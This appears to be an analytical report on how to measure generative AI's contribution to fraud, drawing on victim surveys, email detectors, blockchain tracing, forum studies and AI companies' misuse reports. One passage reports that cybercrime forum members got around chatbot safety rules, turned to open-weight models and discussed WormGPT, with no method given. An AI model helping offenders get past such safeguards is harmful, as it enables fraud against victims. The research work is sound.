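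Both American surveys suggest that people with larger losses report more often. In Morgan's data, the 14 percent of victims who told the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for the rest, and accounted for 45 percent of all the money lost. Gallup found that victims reported 3 percent of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. The sample contains few federal reports, and the 3 percent probably comes from three or four people, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

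Because of this pattern, complaint counts can rise even when the number of frauds doesn't. Suppose there are 10,000 frauds a year, with 2,500 in the group with the smallest losses, 5,000 in the middle group and 2,500 in the group with the largest, which is close to Gallup's distribution. At Gallup's rates, victims would send 1,125 reports to federal agencies. If losses grew so that the groups became 1,500, 4,500 and 4,000, the agencies would receive 1,340 reports, an increase of 19 percent, from the same number of frauds. AI could cause this by helping offenders take more from each victim, but so could inflation or a shift from fake shops to fake investments.

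### When a few people lose most of the money

Gallup's $68 billion estimate is much less certain than its 6 percent estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the dollar figure runs from $33 billion to $114 billion because losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of victims account for most of the money.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why surveys measure heavy-tailed losses badly. Respondents can't report a loss below zero, but they can overstate one without limit, so errors don't cancel out. In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, the researchers threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The same problem appears in surveys of sexual partners, where men report, on average, three to nine times as many female partners as women report male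 ones. The two averages should be equal, and most of the gap comes from a few men who claim very large numbers.

The same arithmetic applies to Gallup's survey, where each respondent stands for about 52,000 adults. If the Ohio teacher had been in the sample, her $40,000 would have added about $2 billion to the national total, or about $21 billion if she had typed an extra zero by mistake.

Chance can also make the estimate too low. IC3 received 72,984 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, with an average loss of about $118,500. A random sample of 5,173 adults would include only one or two of these people on average, and could easily include none. Gallup describes its more costly scams as reaching tens of thousands of dollars, so its survey may well have missed losses of this size. Most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution give an average that is too low, while a few give one that is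 far too high. The 2017 supplement was ten times the size of Gallup's survey and still found too few victims of investment fraud to publish their losses. This is a serious gap in measuring harm from AI, because investment fraud made up most of the losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related.

Florêncio and Herley suggest dividing the mean loss by the median as a quick test of a survey's reliability. For household wealth in the United States, the ratio is about four. Above that level, they argue, a survey would need an impractically large sample. The ratio in Gallup's survey is about eleven. Wealth researchers get around this problem by separately sampling very rich households, but there is no list of people who will lose large sums to scams.

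Florêncio and Herley conclude that the cybercrime loss surveys of their time deserved no trust. That seems too harsh on Gallup, which published the median as well as the mean, as they recommend, and also gave a confidence interval. It is also too harsh on estimates of the number of victims, because a person who gives a wildly wrong figure for their loss still counts as only one victim. But Florêncio and Herley also point out that false reports can distort these counts. If 1 percent of the population has experienced something and another 1 percent falsely say they have, half of the apparent cases are false. The same problem is central to the long dispute over surveys of defensive gun use, and it arises when surveys ask victims about AI.

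### What the 12 percent means

Respondents told Gallup that 12 percent of the scams, or about 57 of the 472, included AI or a deepfake. The sampling error alone is around three percentage points either way. The FBI labeled 2.2 percent of IC3 complaints "AI Related" in the same year. Much of the difference is probably because Gallup listed AI among several features and asked about each one, while a complaint gets the FBI's label only if it refers to AI.

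Gallup itself warns that victims may find it hard to detect AI. They can make two kinds of mistake, and it is possible to correct for both if we know how common they are. The detection rate is the share of scams involving AI in which the victim says so. The false-positive rate is the share of scams without AI in which the victim says there was some. The observed share combines the AI scams that victims recognise with the other scams that they mislabel, and rearranging that sum gives:

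true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Nobody has measured these rates for scam victims, so the rates in this table are invented. Both columns produce Gallup's 12 percent.

| | Many false alarms | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (invented) | 50% | 30% |
| False-positive rate (invented) | 10% | 2% |
| True share of scams involving AI | 5% | 36% |
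| AI scams among the 472 | 24 | 169 |
| AI scams that victims recognised | 12 | 51 |
| Other scams that victims put down to AI | 45 | 6 |
| Total "yes" answers | 57 | 57 |

In the first column, almost four in five of the "yes" answers are wrong, and AI is less than half as common as the survey suggests. Nearly all the "yes" answers in the second column are right, but AI is three times as common as the survey suggests. Neither set of rates is absurd. A victim who only exchanged text messages has little evidence of whether AI was used, which suggests a low detection rate. Victims of a fake AI trading program might say yes even if the scammer used no AI, just as their complaints might get the FBI's label.

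Opinion polls suggest that people are ready to suspect AI. In U.S. News' *Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,252 American adults, a majority said that AI is making scam messages harder to identify. InvestmentNews' *Americans see fraud everywhere* reports a poll for the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners. In that poll, 71 percent of people said they could spot traditional phone and email scams, but people were less confident about AI-generated voices and deepfake video calls. Someone who believes that AI scams are common and hard to spot may blame AI after falling for an ordinary scam, but neither poll tested how often people can tell whether a scam used AI.

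The correction also magnifies sampling error. With the first set of invented rates, an observed share of 15 percent would imply a true share of 12.5 percent, while an observed share of 9 percent would imply an impossible negative share. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not reduce the uncertainty about the error rates.

Repeating the survey every year would not necessarily reveal the trend either. Suppose AI is involved in a steady 10 percent of scams and victims recognise it 40 percent of the time. If news coverage raises the share of other victims who wrongly report AI involvement from 2 to 6 percent, the observed share of AI scams goes from 5.8 to 9.4 percent. That is an apparent increase of more than half, with no change in the true share.

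Even a perfectly corrected figure would only estimate p, the share of successful frauds that involve AI. Victims can't report R because they don't know whether the same offender would have succeeded without AI.

### Better questions

Survey designers could get more reliable answers by asking victims what they saw and heard, and leaving analysts to judge whether AI was involved. People can describe an email or a phone call they received, but they often can't say what happened out of their sight. Tests by Cantor and colleagues give some support to this approach. When they asked people how they had first heard about a fraudulent offer, about 30 of 40 answers were in the right category. Many victims of identity theft, however, could only guess how the thief had obtained their information.

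To look for signs of AI, a survey could ask whether the victim heard a voice they recognised, saw a video of a public figure or spoke to someone on a live video call. It could also ask how quickly and at what hours replies came. People who say that AI was involved could be asked how they know, since a bank's investigation is better evidence than a hunch. Cantor and colleagues recommend collecting a short summary of the incident in several parts of the crime survey, which would help staff to catch misunderstandings. Researchers could also ask victims to share the messages or recordings they kept.

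None of these features proves that an offender used AI. Criminals can imitate a relative's voice without software, or edit real footage of a celebrity. Multi-stage scams are also hard to fit into a questionnaire. Some of the people Cantor and colleagues interviewed didn't know how to answer when a friend or an email had sent them to a website, and others found no category for a video call.

Observable features are useful because researchers can compare how common they were before and after generative AI. Morgan, for instance, estimated that 45,440 Americans lost money in 2017 to someone posing as a family member, a type of scam that people now associate with cloned voices. A large increase in such scams since then would be better evidence than a count of victims who suspected AI. But the 2017 estimate comes from only about ten respondents, so even a doubling in a new survey of the same size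 could be due to chance.

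## Traces of AI in scam messages, payments and incident collections

Spam filters collect scam emails, public ledgers record cryptocurrency payments, and journalists report some of the more striking cases. Researchers can search these records for signs of AI, even when the victim noticed none. In email, at least, they find far more AI than victims report.

### AI-written email

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They could not know for certain whether a person or a language model wrote any particular email. Like Shin and colleagues in their study of consumer complaints, they used texts from before ChatGPT's release,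 which people almost certainly wrote, to check how often the detectors raised false alarms. They also had language models write a varied set of emails to check that the detectors could recognise AI text.

All three detectors used in the study showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT came out. Using the most precise one, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI generated at least 51 percent of the spam and about 14 percent of the business email compromise messages.

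This method assumes that human scammers still write as they did in 2022. If they now copy chatbot-written templates or have picked up a chatbot's style, false alarms will have become more common, and the old emails won't show the increase. The detectors may also miss text from models or prompts that the researchers didn't test. Hao and colleagues chose the detector that raised the fewest false alarms, so their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. Researchers also can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the whole email or only tidied a human draft, because, as CybersecAsia notes, only the content of an attack is visible.

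The dataset also leaves out any email that got past Barracuda's filters, which matters if AI helps emails evade them. Much spam is unwanted advertising, so the 14 percent is the more relevant figure for fraud. It is nearly thirty times the 0.5 percent of business email compromise complaints that the FBI labelled "AI Related" in 2025. The email figure covers attempts, while the complaints mostly come from people who lost money, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Most victims of AI-written emails probably don't realise, or don't mention, that AI wrote them.

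The difference between attempts and successes matters for estimating p, the share of successful frauds that involve AI. If 14 percent of the messages are AI-written, they account for about 25 percent of successes when they succeed twice as often as the others, and about 8 percent when they succeed half as often.

Newer measurements disagree widely. KnowBe4 puts the AI-driven share of phishing attacks at 86 percent, according to Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches, had a much lower figure in 2025, according to DomainTools. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) uses emails that got past filters and that employees then reported. Both Hoxhunt and KnowBe4 sell anti-phishing training.

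| Source | Emails | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam, April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise, April 2025 | About 14% |
| Verizon, via DomainTools | Malicious emails, 2025 report | About 10% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported threats before December 2025 | 1–4% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported threats, December 2025 | 56% |
| Hoxhunt | Reported threats, January 2026 | 40% |
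| KnowBe4, via Security MEA | Phishing attacks | 86% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of email, such as mass spam, targeted fraud and messages that got past a filter. "AI-driven" could also cover much more than AI-written text. Hoxhunt's figure rose from 4 to 56 percent in one month and fell to 40 percent the next, which looks more like the effect of a few big campaigns, or of a change in how the company classifies emails, than a lasting change in how criminals work. *AI-Generated Phishing Emails* (Leo, 2026) wrongly describes the rise as a fourteenfold surge over three years.

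### More AI text without more fraud

If a gang starts using a chatbot to rewrite its usual scam emails, the share of scam emails written with AI rises, but the gang may not send more emails or defraud more people. An increase in fraud would have to appear as more attempts or a higher success rate.

The number of phishing attempts doesn't seem to have risen much. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, recorded 3.8 million phishing websites reported to it in 2025, compared with 3.76 million in 2024. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), June 2026 had the highest monthly count since April 2023, but the quarter's total was about 5 percent below that of the same quarter in 2025. These counts are incomplete because some email systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG. They might also miss an increase in messages,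 since one site can serve thousands of different emails.

A single gang can also cause much of a rise in fraud attempts. Fortra, a security company that supplies data to APWG, saw 88 percent more attempts at wire-transfer fraud by business email compromise in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. It traced much of the increase to Scripted Sparrow, a gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching, with a forged email exchange to make them look approved. Someone who saw only the overall increase might easily have attributed it to AI.

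There is less evidence on success rates, but it points the same way. Verizon found in 2025 that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable, according to CIO Dive. Verizon's 2026 report again found no measurable rise in phishing success, according to *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, which Decarne wrote for the email security company Mimecast. Decarne expects a rise later. Verizon's data cover breaches of organisations, so they provide little evidence about scams on individuals.

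The effect may be weak partly because offenders mostly use AI for small improvements. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got through.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models wrote emails using details from the targets' social media. The study rated between 75 and 92 percent of these emails as personalised, depending on the model, compared with 8.6 percent of real spear-phishing emails from APWG's collection. It attributes most of the difference to the social media details rather than to fluent writing. Some of the real emails may also have been AI-assisted, but few offenders in that sample seem to have used AI for the kind of tailoring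 most likely to raise the success rate.

Researchers have even less evidence of AI's role in scam text messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile scams that people posted on Reddit, could not separate human from AI-written messages or estimate how much AI had contributed. It also notes that cheap phishing kits, which contain ready-made fake websites and messages, spread during the same period. These kits make it easier for unskilled offenders to start, which is also one of the main effects people expect from AI.

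### Payments to AI vendors

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger lists wallet addresses rather than names, so analysts must work out which wallets belong to scammers and which to their suppliers. Chainalysis, a company that does this for governments and banks, looked for scam operations that had paid Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) presented the results to a US Senate committee.

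| | Paid an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Revenue per transfer (rough) | $138 | $133 | 1.0 |

The last row is the second divided by the third. It mixes a median with an average, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the AI-linked operations received more payments rather than bigger ones. Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, describing the gap as the same operation reaching and converting more people. But Chainalysis compared different operations, and a big operation receives more payments than a small one with or without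 AI.

Differences in size alone could produce the whole gap. For example, there might be 100 large operations that take $5 million each and 900 small ones that take $500,000 each, with AI making no difference to any of them. If 60 of the large operations and 45 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average about $3.1 million and the rest about $700,000, nearly the same as the averages Chainalysis found.

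The company's figures for other tools make this explanation more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit that costs a few hundred dollars can't plausibly multiply an ordinary scammer's income by 688. Serious operations buy more equipment, including AI tools.

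Large operations are also easier to link to an AI vendor. The more wallets Chainalysis has traced to a scam, the more revenue it can count and the better its chance of finding a payment for AI. But many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven acknowledges, and others presumably use free chatbots. Chainalysis puts them in the group without AI, an error in the opposite direction that would hide part of any real effect.

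A better test would follow each operation from before it first paid an AI vendor and compare its growth with that of same-sized operations that hadn't yet paid one. Even then, a gang might have bought AI because it was already expanding.

### Incident collections

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, most of them news articles. Its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a more automated monitor. Software picks out news articles about harm from AI, and AI writes a summary of each case.

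A fraud gets into either collection only if somebody suspects AI, a journalist thinks the story is worth reporting and the article mentions AI. A chatbot-written email that costs a plumber $900 will almost never meet these conditions, while the faked video call in Hong Kong easily does. The number of entries therefore depends heavily on how interested the press is in AI, and it can't be used to calculate the share of frauds that involve AI because there is no matching count of frauds without it.

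The entries can also be wrong or hard to count. The monitor logged the study of Barracuda's emails as a case. That entry, OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), states that AI generates over half of all spam and malicious emails, but the study used one company's data and found 51 percent for spam and 14 percent for business email compromise. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), combines several separate hacks into a total of more than $600 million. Anyone adding up losses from the monitor could attribute all of that money to AI.

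Incident collections are more useful for learning what offenders have tried. One well-documented case is enough to show that a method exists, and the date of the earliest case gives a rough idea of when offenders began using it.

### Two numbers that travelled

Chainalysis reported that impersonation scams grew by 1,400 percent between 2024 and 2025, a figure The Next Web used in its headline. Asia Times carried the company's longer account. Chainalysis calculated the figure by tracing money to wallets it classes as belonging to impersonation scams, whether or not the scammers used AI.

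Chainalysis gives two main examples and doesn't mention AI in describing either. In one, a Chinese-speaking network used phishing kits to send Americans fake road toll notices. In the other, prosecutors say, a man in Brooklyn and his accomplices posed as staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and took nearly $16 million, helped by customer data obtained through bribery.

The percentage also depends on how Chainalysis classifies scams and when it counts them. Chainalysis says that scam categories are becoming less distinct, so a scam it once filed under investment fraud might now count as impersonation. Its totals grow as it identifies more wallets. For example, it raised its 2024 total for all cryptocurrency scams from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Its first count for 2025, $14 billion, is 41 percent above the first count for 2024 but 17 percent above the revised one.

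Deloitte's 2024 forecast of fraud losses in the United States has spread even further. Its Center for Financial Services projected that generative AI could enable these losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast covers all fraud, including fraud that has nothing to do with AI, but people often quote the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud. Deloitte used data from the FBI's complaint centre, and the forecast's starting point is close to the $12.5 billion in losses of every kind that victims reported to the centre in 2023.

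Deloitte's figure of $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, implies growth of about 34 percent a year. Losses reported to the FBI grew faster than that before ChatGPT, from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 43 percent a year. In 2025 they were $20.9 billion, slightly below the $22 billion that 34 percent annual growth would have produced. Even if losses reach $40 billion in 2027, that won't show that AI caused the increase, since the earlier trend could have taken them there without it.

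### How to audit a sample of cases

All these sources look at whatever cases happen to be visible. An agency that receives fraud reports could instead investigate a random sample of them thoroughly. It might work like this:

1. The agency draws cases at random from all the fraud reports it received over, say, three months. It picks a higher proportion of the reports that mention AI or involve large losses, because these are rare, and records the chance that each report had of being selected.
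2. Investigators contact the victims quickly, before messages and accounts disappear. With the victims' permission they collect the original emails, chat logs, recordings and videos. They ask banks, phone companies and platforms for data on the offenders' accounts, such as how many conversations each account held at once, and ask AI companies whether they have banned any account connected to the scam.
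3. Staff remove anything that reveals whether the victim suspected AI. They then mix in test cases whose origin they know, including recent scams written or voiced by people and imitations made with current AI tools.
4. Two examiners independently judge whether the offender used AI in each case, and for what. Their results on the test cases give the detection and false-positive rates for text, audio and video separately, and analysts use these to correct the count, as with the survey answers.
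5. Analysts weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the sample represents all the reports. They repeat the calculation with the money lost, to get AI's share of losses as well as of cases.

If the retired teacher in Ohio still had the link to the video, the examiners could test it without relying on her suspicions.

The weighting in the last step makes a large difference. Suppose the FBI had audited its 2025 complaints by examining 1,000 of the 22,364 labelled "AI Related" and 1,000 of the other 986,233. Suppose that, after correction, it found AI in 70 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second. The plain average is 42.5 percent, but the weighted share is about 16 percent, because unlabelled complaints are far more common. The margin of sampling error would be a little over two percentage points either way, before allowing for uncertainty about the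 examiners' error rates.

Missing evidence would probably be a bigger problem than sample size. If a third of the victims had deleted everything, and the examiners found AI in 16 percent of the remaining cases, the true share could be anywhere from 11 to 44 percent. Some uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot which excuse to give for a delayed withdrawal, also leave no trace in what the victim received. The test cases would need regular replacement, because an examiner who can spot last year's cloned voices may miss newer ones.

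A good audit would give a reliable value of p for reported fraud, which nobody has now, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about R, the effect of AI on the number of successful frauds. Examiners can establish that software produced the voice on a recording, but they can't tell from the recording whether the caller would have got the money with an ordinary voice and a good story.

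## Evidence from offenders and from AI companies

Offenders know whether they used AI, and many can compare their earnings with those from before they had it. Researchers can rarely question them, but they can read what offenders write to one another on forums, and AI companies can read what offenders type into chatbots. Reporters and investigators have also interviewed people who worked in scam compounds, sites mainly in Southeast Asia where criminal groups keep large workforces to defraud people around the world. The forum studies find that AI has changed little, while accounts of the compounds describe it as part of daily work.

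### What forum members do with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms related to AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

They found little disruption. Sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. Many people who tried these tools found them of little use, and the apparent developers of one admitted that a mainstream chatbot with its restrictions removed would work as well. Coding assistants saved time for people who could already program but helped beginners little, because the forums already offer ready-made scripts that take almost no skill to use. This is evidence against a large AI-driven rise in the number of offenders, at least in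 hacking.

Forum members mostly adopted AI in high-volume schemes that earn very little per attempt. They filled websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, sold generated e-books, ran social media bots and expanded some romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual work. Website operators complained that their advertising income fell when Google began to answer searches with AI summaries, and they responded by generating more pages. A count of AI-written pages would have risen rapidly while the business became less profitable.

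The forums also provide some evidence on safeguards. Early on, members often got around the safety rules of mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually failed within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people get around them. They suggest measuring how well a safeguard works by tracking what sellers charge to get around it.

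That conclusion seems reasonable, although it relies on complaints, and people with a working method have less reason to complain. Safeguards are probably also less effective against requests that look innocent. A chatbot can refuse to write malicious software, but it can't easily detect whether a friendly message it translates is part of a romance scam.

### How the sampling method changed the results

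Hughes and colleagues drew three samples from the 97,895 threads, which were too many to read closely. The first was 300 threads chosen at random, spread across forums and dates. The second was another 300, spread across topics that software had identified. The third was 2,603 threads that a language model picked out as being about "vibe coding" and "vibe hacking", which mean getting AI to write software or carry out attacks from plain-language requests.

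The threads that the model picked were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI, and about four in five were relevant. But the researchers judged that this sample alone would have been "wholly misleading", because it was overwhelmingly about coding, which they had told the model to look for. The other samples showed uses of AI that were far more common on the forums but absent from the model's selection. The model also got almost every label wrong on finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. A security company that searches forums for examples of AI-assisted hacking could similarly find plenty of vivid quotations and miss more common uses of AI.

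The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The main change was that members began using coding assistants widely from January 2026, especially Anthropic's Claude. They used them mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and beginners still struggled. Many announced software they had finished with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work. An assistant gives little advantage if competitors all have the same one.

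This update relies heavily on the method that had proved misleading. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, so they may have seen more discussion of coding than is typical. However, a separate count of product names supports the basic finding, since mentions of Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026.

### AI on a dark-web fraud forum

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked more specifically at fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, an English-language dark web forum. They searched these for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots and image generators.

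Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent, contained any of these terms. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. Some increase was inevitable, because the most common term was "ChatGPT", which was not in use before the release.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
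| Fraud techniques and refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Well over half of the mentions came from the hacking community. The communities on banks and money laundering had only eight between them, and none until May 2024. Their small size doesn't fully explain the low number, because they would have had about 30 mentions if they had mentioned AI as often as the communities on fraud techniques.

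This fits with the lack of discussion about using AI agents for cashing out that Hughes and colleagues found. But Sundriyal and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether AI is of little use at these stages. Adoption may just be slower there, or people who move stolen money may avoid discussing their methods where others can read them.

### Why talk is a weak guide to use

Forum discussion can exaggerate how much offenders use AI. WormGPT and similar products attracted a lot of attention on the forums the Cambridge team studied, but there was no significant sign that they helped beginners write working tools. Much of the discussion of deepfakes there was about news reports. A keyword count such as the one for Dread gives equal weight to a scammer who recommends a chatbot, one who mocks it and one who asks whether a newspaper story is true.

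AI use can also grow while discussion of it declines. Threads about automating articles with AI peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed to ask about them. A scammer who routinely translates every message with a chatbot has little reason to mention it.

People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep it secret, and people who sell courses or software have a reason to exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, the forums would by now have a market in specialised tools and guides, and they found very little of one. This argument is good for methods that one person can package and sell to many others, but weaker for a gang that has built its own system and doesn't want to help its competitors.

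Researchers can use urine tests to check what arrestees say about their drug use. The nearest equivalent for AI use is AI companies' records of what people ask their models to do.

### What AI companies can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. They used ChatGPT to create fake personas, write and translate messages, and make images of forged documents. They also used it for administration, such as recording workers' debts and fines.

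Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a more automated scheme aimed at Indonesian men. Social media adverts sent them to a chatbot that posed as a dating service's receptionist. Human workers then took over and used ChatGPT to help press the men for increasingly large payments.

According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scam activity that the company disrupted fitted AI into existing types of scam, and scammers mostly asked for help with fairly simple tasks such as translation. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI also judged that AI-generated content did not by itself determine an operation's success. It thought targeted adverts were a key reason people responded to the dating scam, although ChatGPT had written the text of those adverts.

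These reports are much better evidence of use than forum posts, because they record offenders at work. They are little help in measuring how common that use is, mainly because of how the companies find and choose cases. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian network began with a lead from WhatsApp. In another case, the scammers sent one of their text messages to an OpenAI investigator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic states that the cases in it are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card data and services that supply synthetic identities. The two reports show that these uses exist, but a longer list in a later report wouldn't show that they had become more common.

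A company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that offenders increasingly seem to use several models, so one company's records may cover only part of a scam. If offenders run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of it. After a company bans a gang, it may not know whether the gang gave up, moved to a competitor or carried on without AI.

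The biggest gap in the evidence is about outcomes, because payments take place outside OpenAI's services and the company has to judge the damage mainly from what scammers type. Their messages suggested that the dating scam dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and brought in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and workers might exaggerate to please their managers. OpenAI's own figures also need some care, since it converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, roughly ten times what it was worth.

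Anthropic tries to go further and assess uplift, which it defines in much the same way as marginal uplift. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its records can show that an offender worked quickly across many targets, but Anthropic can only estimate how fast the same offender would have worked without Claude.

### Checking scams and running them

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It estimated that people made millions of these checks a month. Potential victims have the same tools as scammers, but these estimates don't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it causes.

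The ratio is probably too favourable. Scammers try to avoid detection, while someone who pastes in a suspicious text message has no reason to hide it, so OpenAI is likely to miss more of the scammers' activity. A scammer can also send one generated message to thousands of phones, while a check usually protects one person, who might have ignored the message anyway.

Suppose people ask ChatGPT three million times a month whether something is a scam, and scammers ask it for help one million times. If one check in 100 prevents a loss, ChatGPT stops 30,000 frauds. If one scammer request in 20 leads to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened, ChatGPT causes 50,000. Other assumptions would reverse the result, and nobody has measured either rate. Marginal uplift leaves out the checks, because potential victims still have ChatGPT in the counterfactual.

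### Inside the scam compounds

C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes in detail the software that compounds use. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates conflict and security, worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. It then examined two sets of tools the scammers had used.

KT Smart Translation translates conversations in more than 100 languages on 14 social media and messaging platforms. Its chatbot suggests replies to help a worker play a role, such as a professional in a technical field. The other product, the 007TG suite, lets workers manage conversations across 15 platforms with automatic or suggested replies. It also helps them pass victims from one scammer to another and lets managers monitor their staff. Its operators shut it down in December 2025.

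These tools could raise two of the four terms in the fraud equation. C4ADS argues that better translation lets compounds recruit workers whatever languages they speak, which could increase the number of offenders. A worker who can hold several conversations at once, in several languages, can also make more attempts.

The interviews show that scammers used these products, but much of what C4ADS reports about individual features comes from the software's code and the vendors' marketing. A feature can exist without workers using it much, so C4ADS writes that the chatbots "likely" help scammers deceive people. It couldn't establish whether the part of the suite that monitors workers' screens used AI models. C4ADS (2026) is less cautious in its summary of the investigation, which says that criminal networks are using AI tools to scale up their operations dramatically. C4ADS didn't measure how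 many people the compounds defrauded before and after they got the tools. It does cite the rise in reported American fraud losses from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, but that period starts before ChatGPT's release and the figures cover all types of fraud.

Former workers say that scam compounds use ordinary chatbots. In *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, two Burmese men described using ChatGPT in compounds. Okindo, a Kenyan who had been in the KK Park compound, said bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. Researchers who ran a controlled experiment on romance scams also interviewed people from the scam industry.

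Without AI, a gang that uses forced labour might make its captives work longer hours or traffic more people who speak the victims' language. AI could therefore save the gang money and trouble while adding fewer fraud victims than the tools' abilities suggest. The number of frauds also depends on events unrelated to software. Okindo got out after Thailand cut off electricity to KK Park and other compounds, which forced his captors to release some of the workers.

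### Whether the sources describe the same offenders

The forum studies and the accounts of professional gangs probably disagree mostly because they cover different people. Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, and many members work alone on small schemes. The researchers acknowledge that their data show little directly about how offenders use AI in consumer and corporate fraud, which seems to be the work of more professional groups. Dread's communities are mainly about hacking, stolen cards and ways to cheat companies. Chinese criminal groups control most of the compounds, and they have managers and departments and can buy software through the messaging app Telegram. The fake investment platform on which the Ohio teacher lost $40,000 looks much more like the work of such a group than of a forum member.

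The sources all describe offenders who mostly use mainstream AI models, often for writing, translation and fake personas, to commit types of fraud that existed long before ChatGPT.

Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues disagree more sharply about how much skill attackers need. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers, and describes individual criminals running hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole millions of payment card records from a technology company. Hughes and colleagues found that AI still mostly helped people who were already skilled. The two sets of data overlap by about seven months, so timing can't fully explain the disagreement. Both could be right, because Anthropic chose exceptional cases while Hughes and colleagues studied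 forums to learn what was typical. Anthropic's cases involve hacking, which affects fraud mainly by supplying stolen data.

People who defend against scams tend to agree with the AI companies. The 43 specialists who took part in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* thought that AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks, but they worked in five fields and only eight to ten specialised in scams. Defenders also see many attempts that fail, so they may notice a rise in attacks even when losses hardly change.

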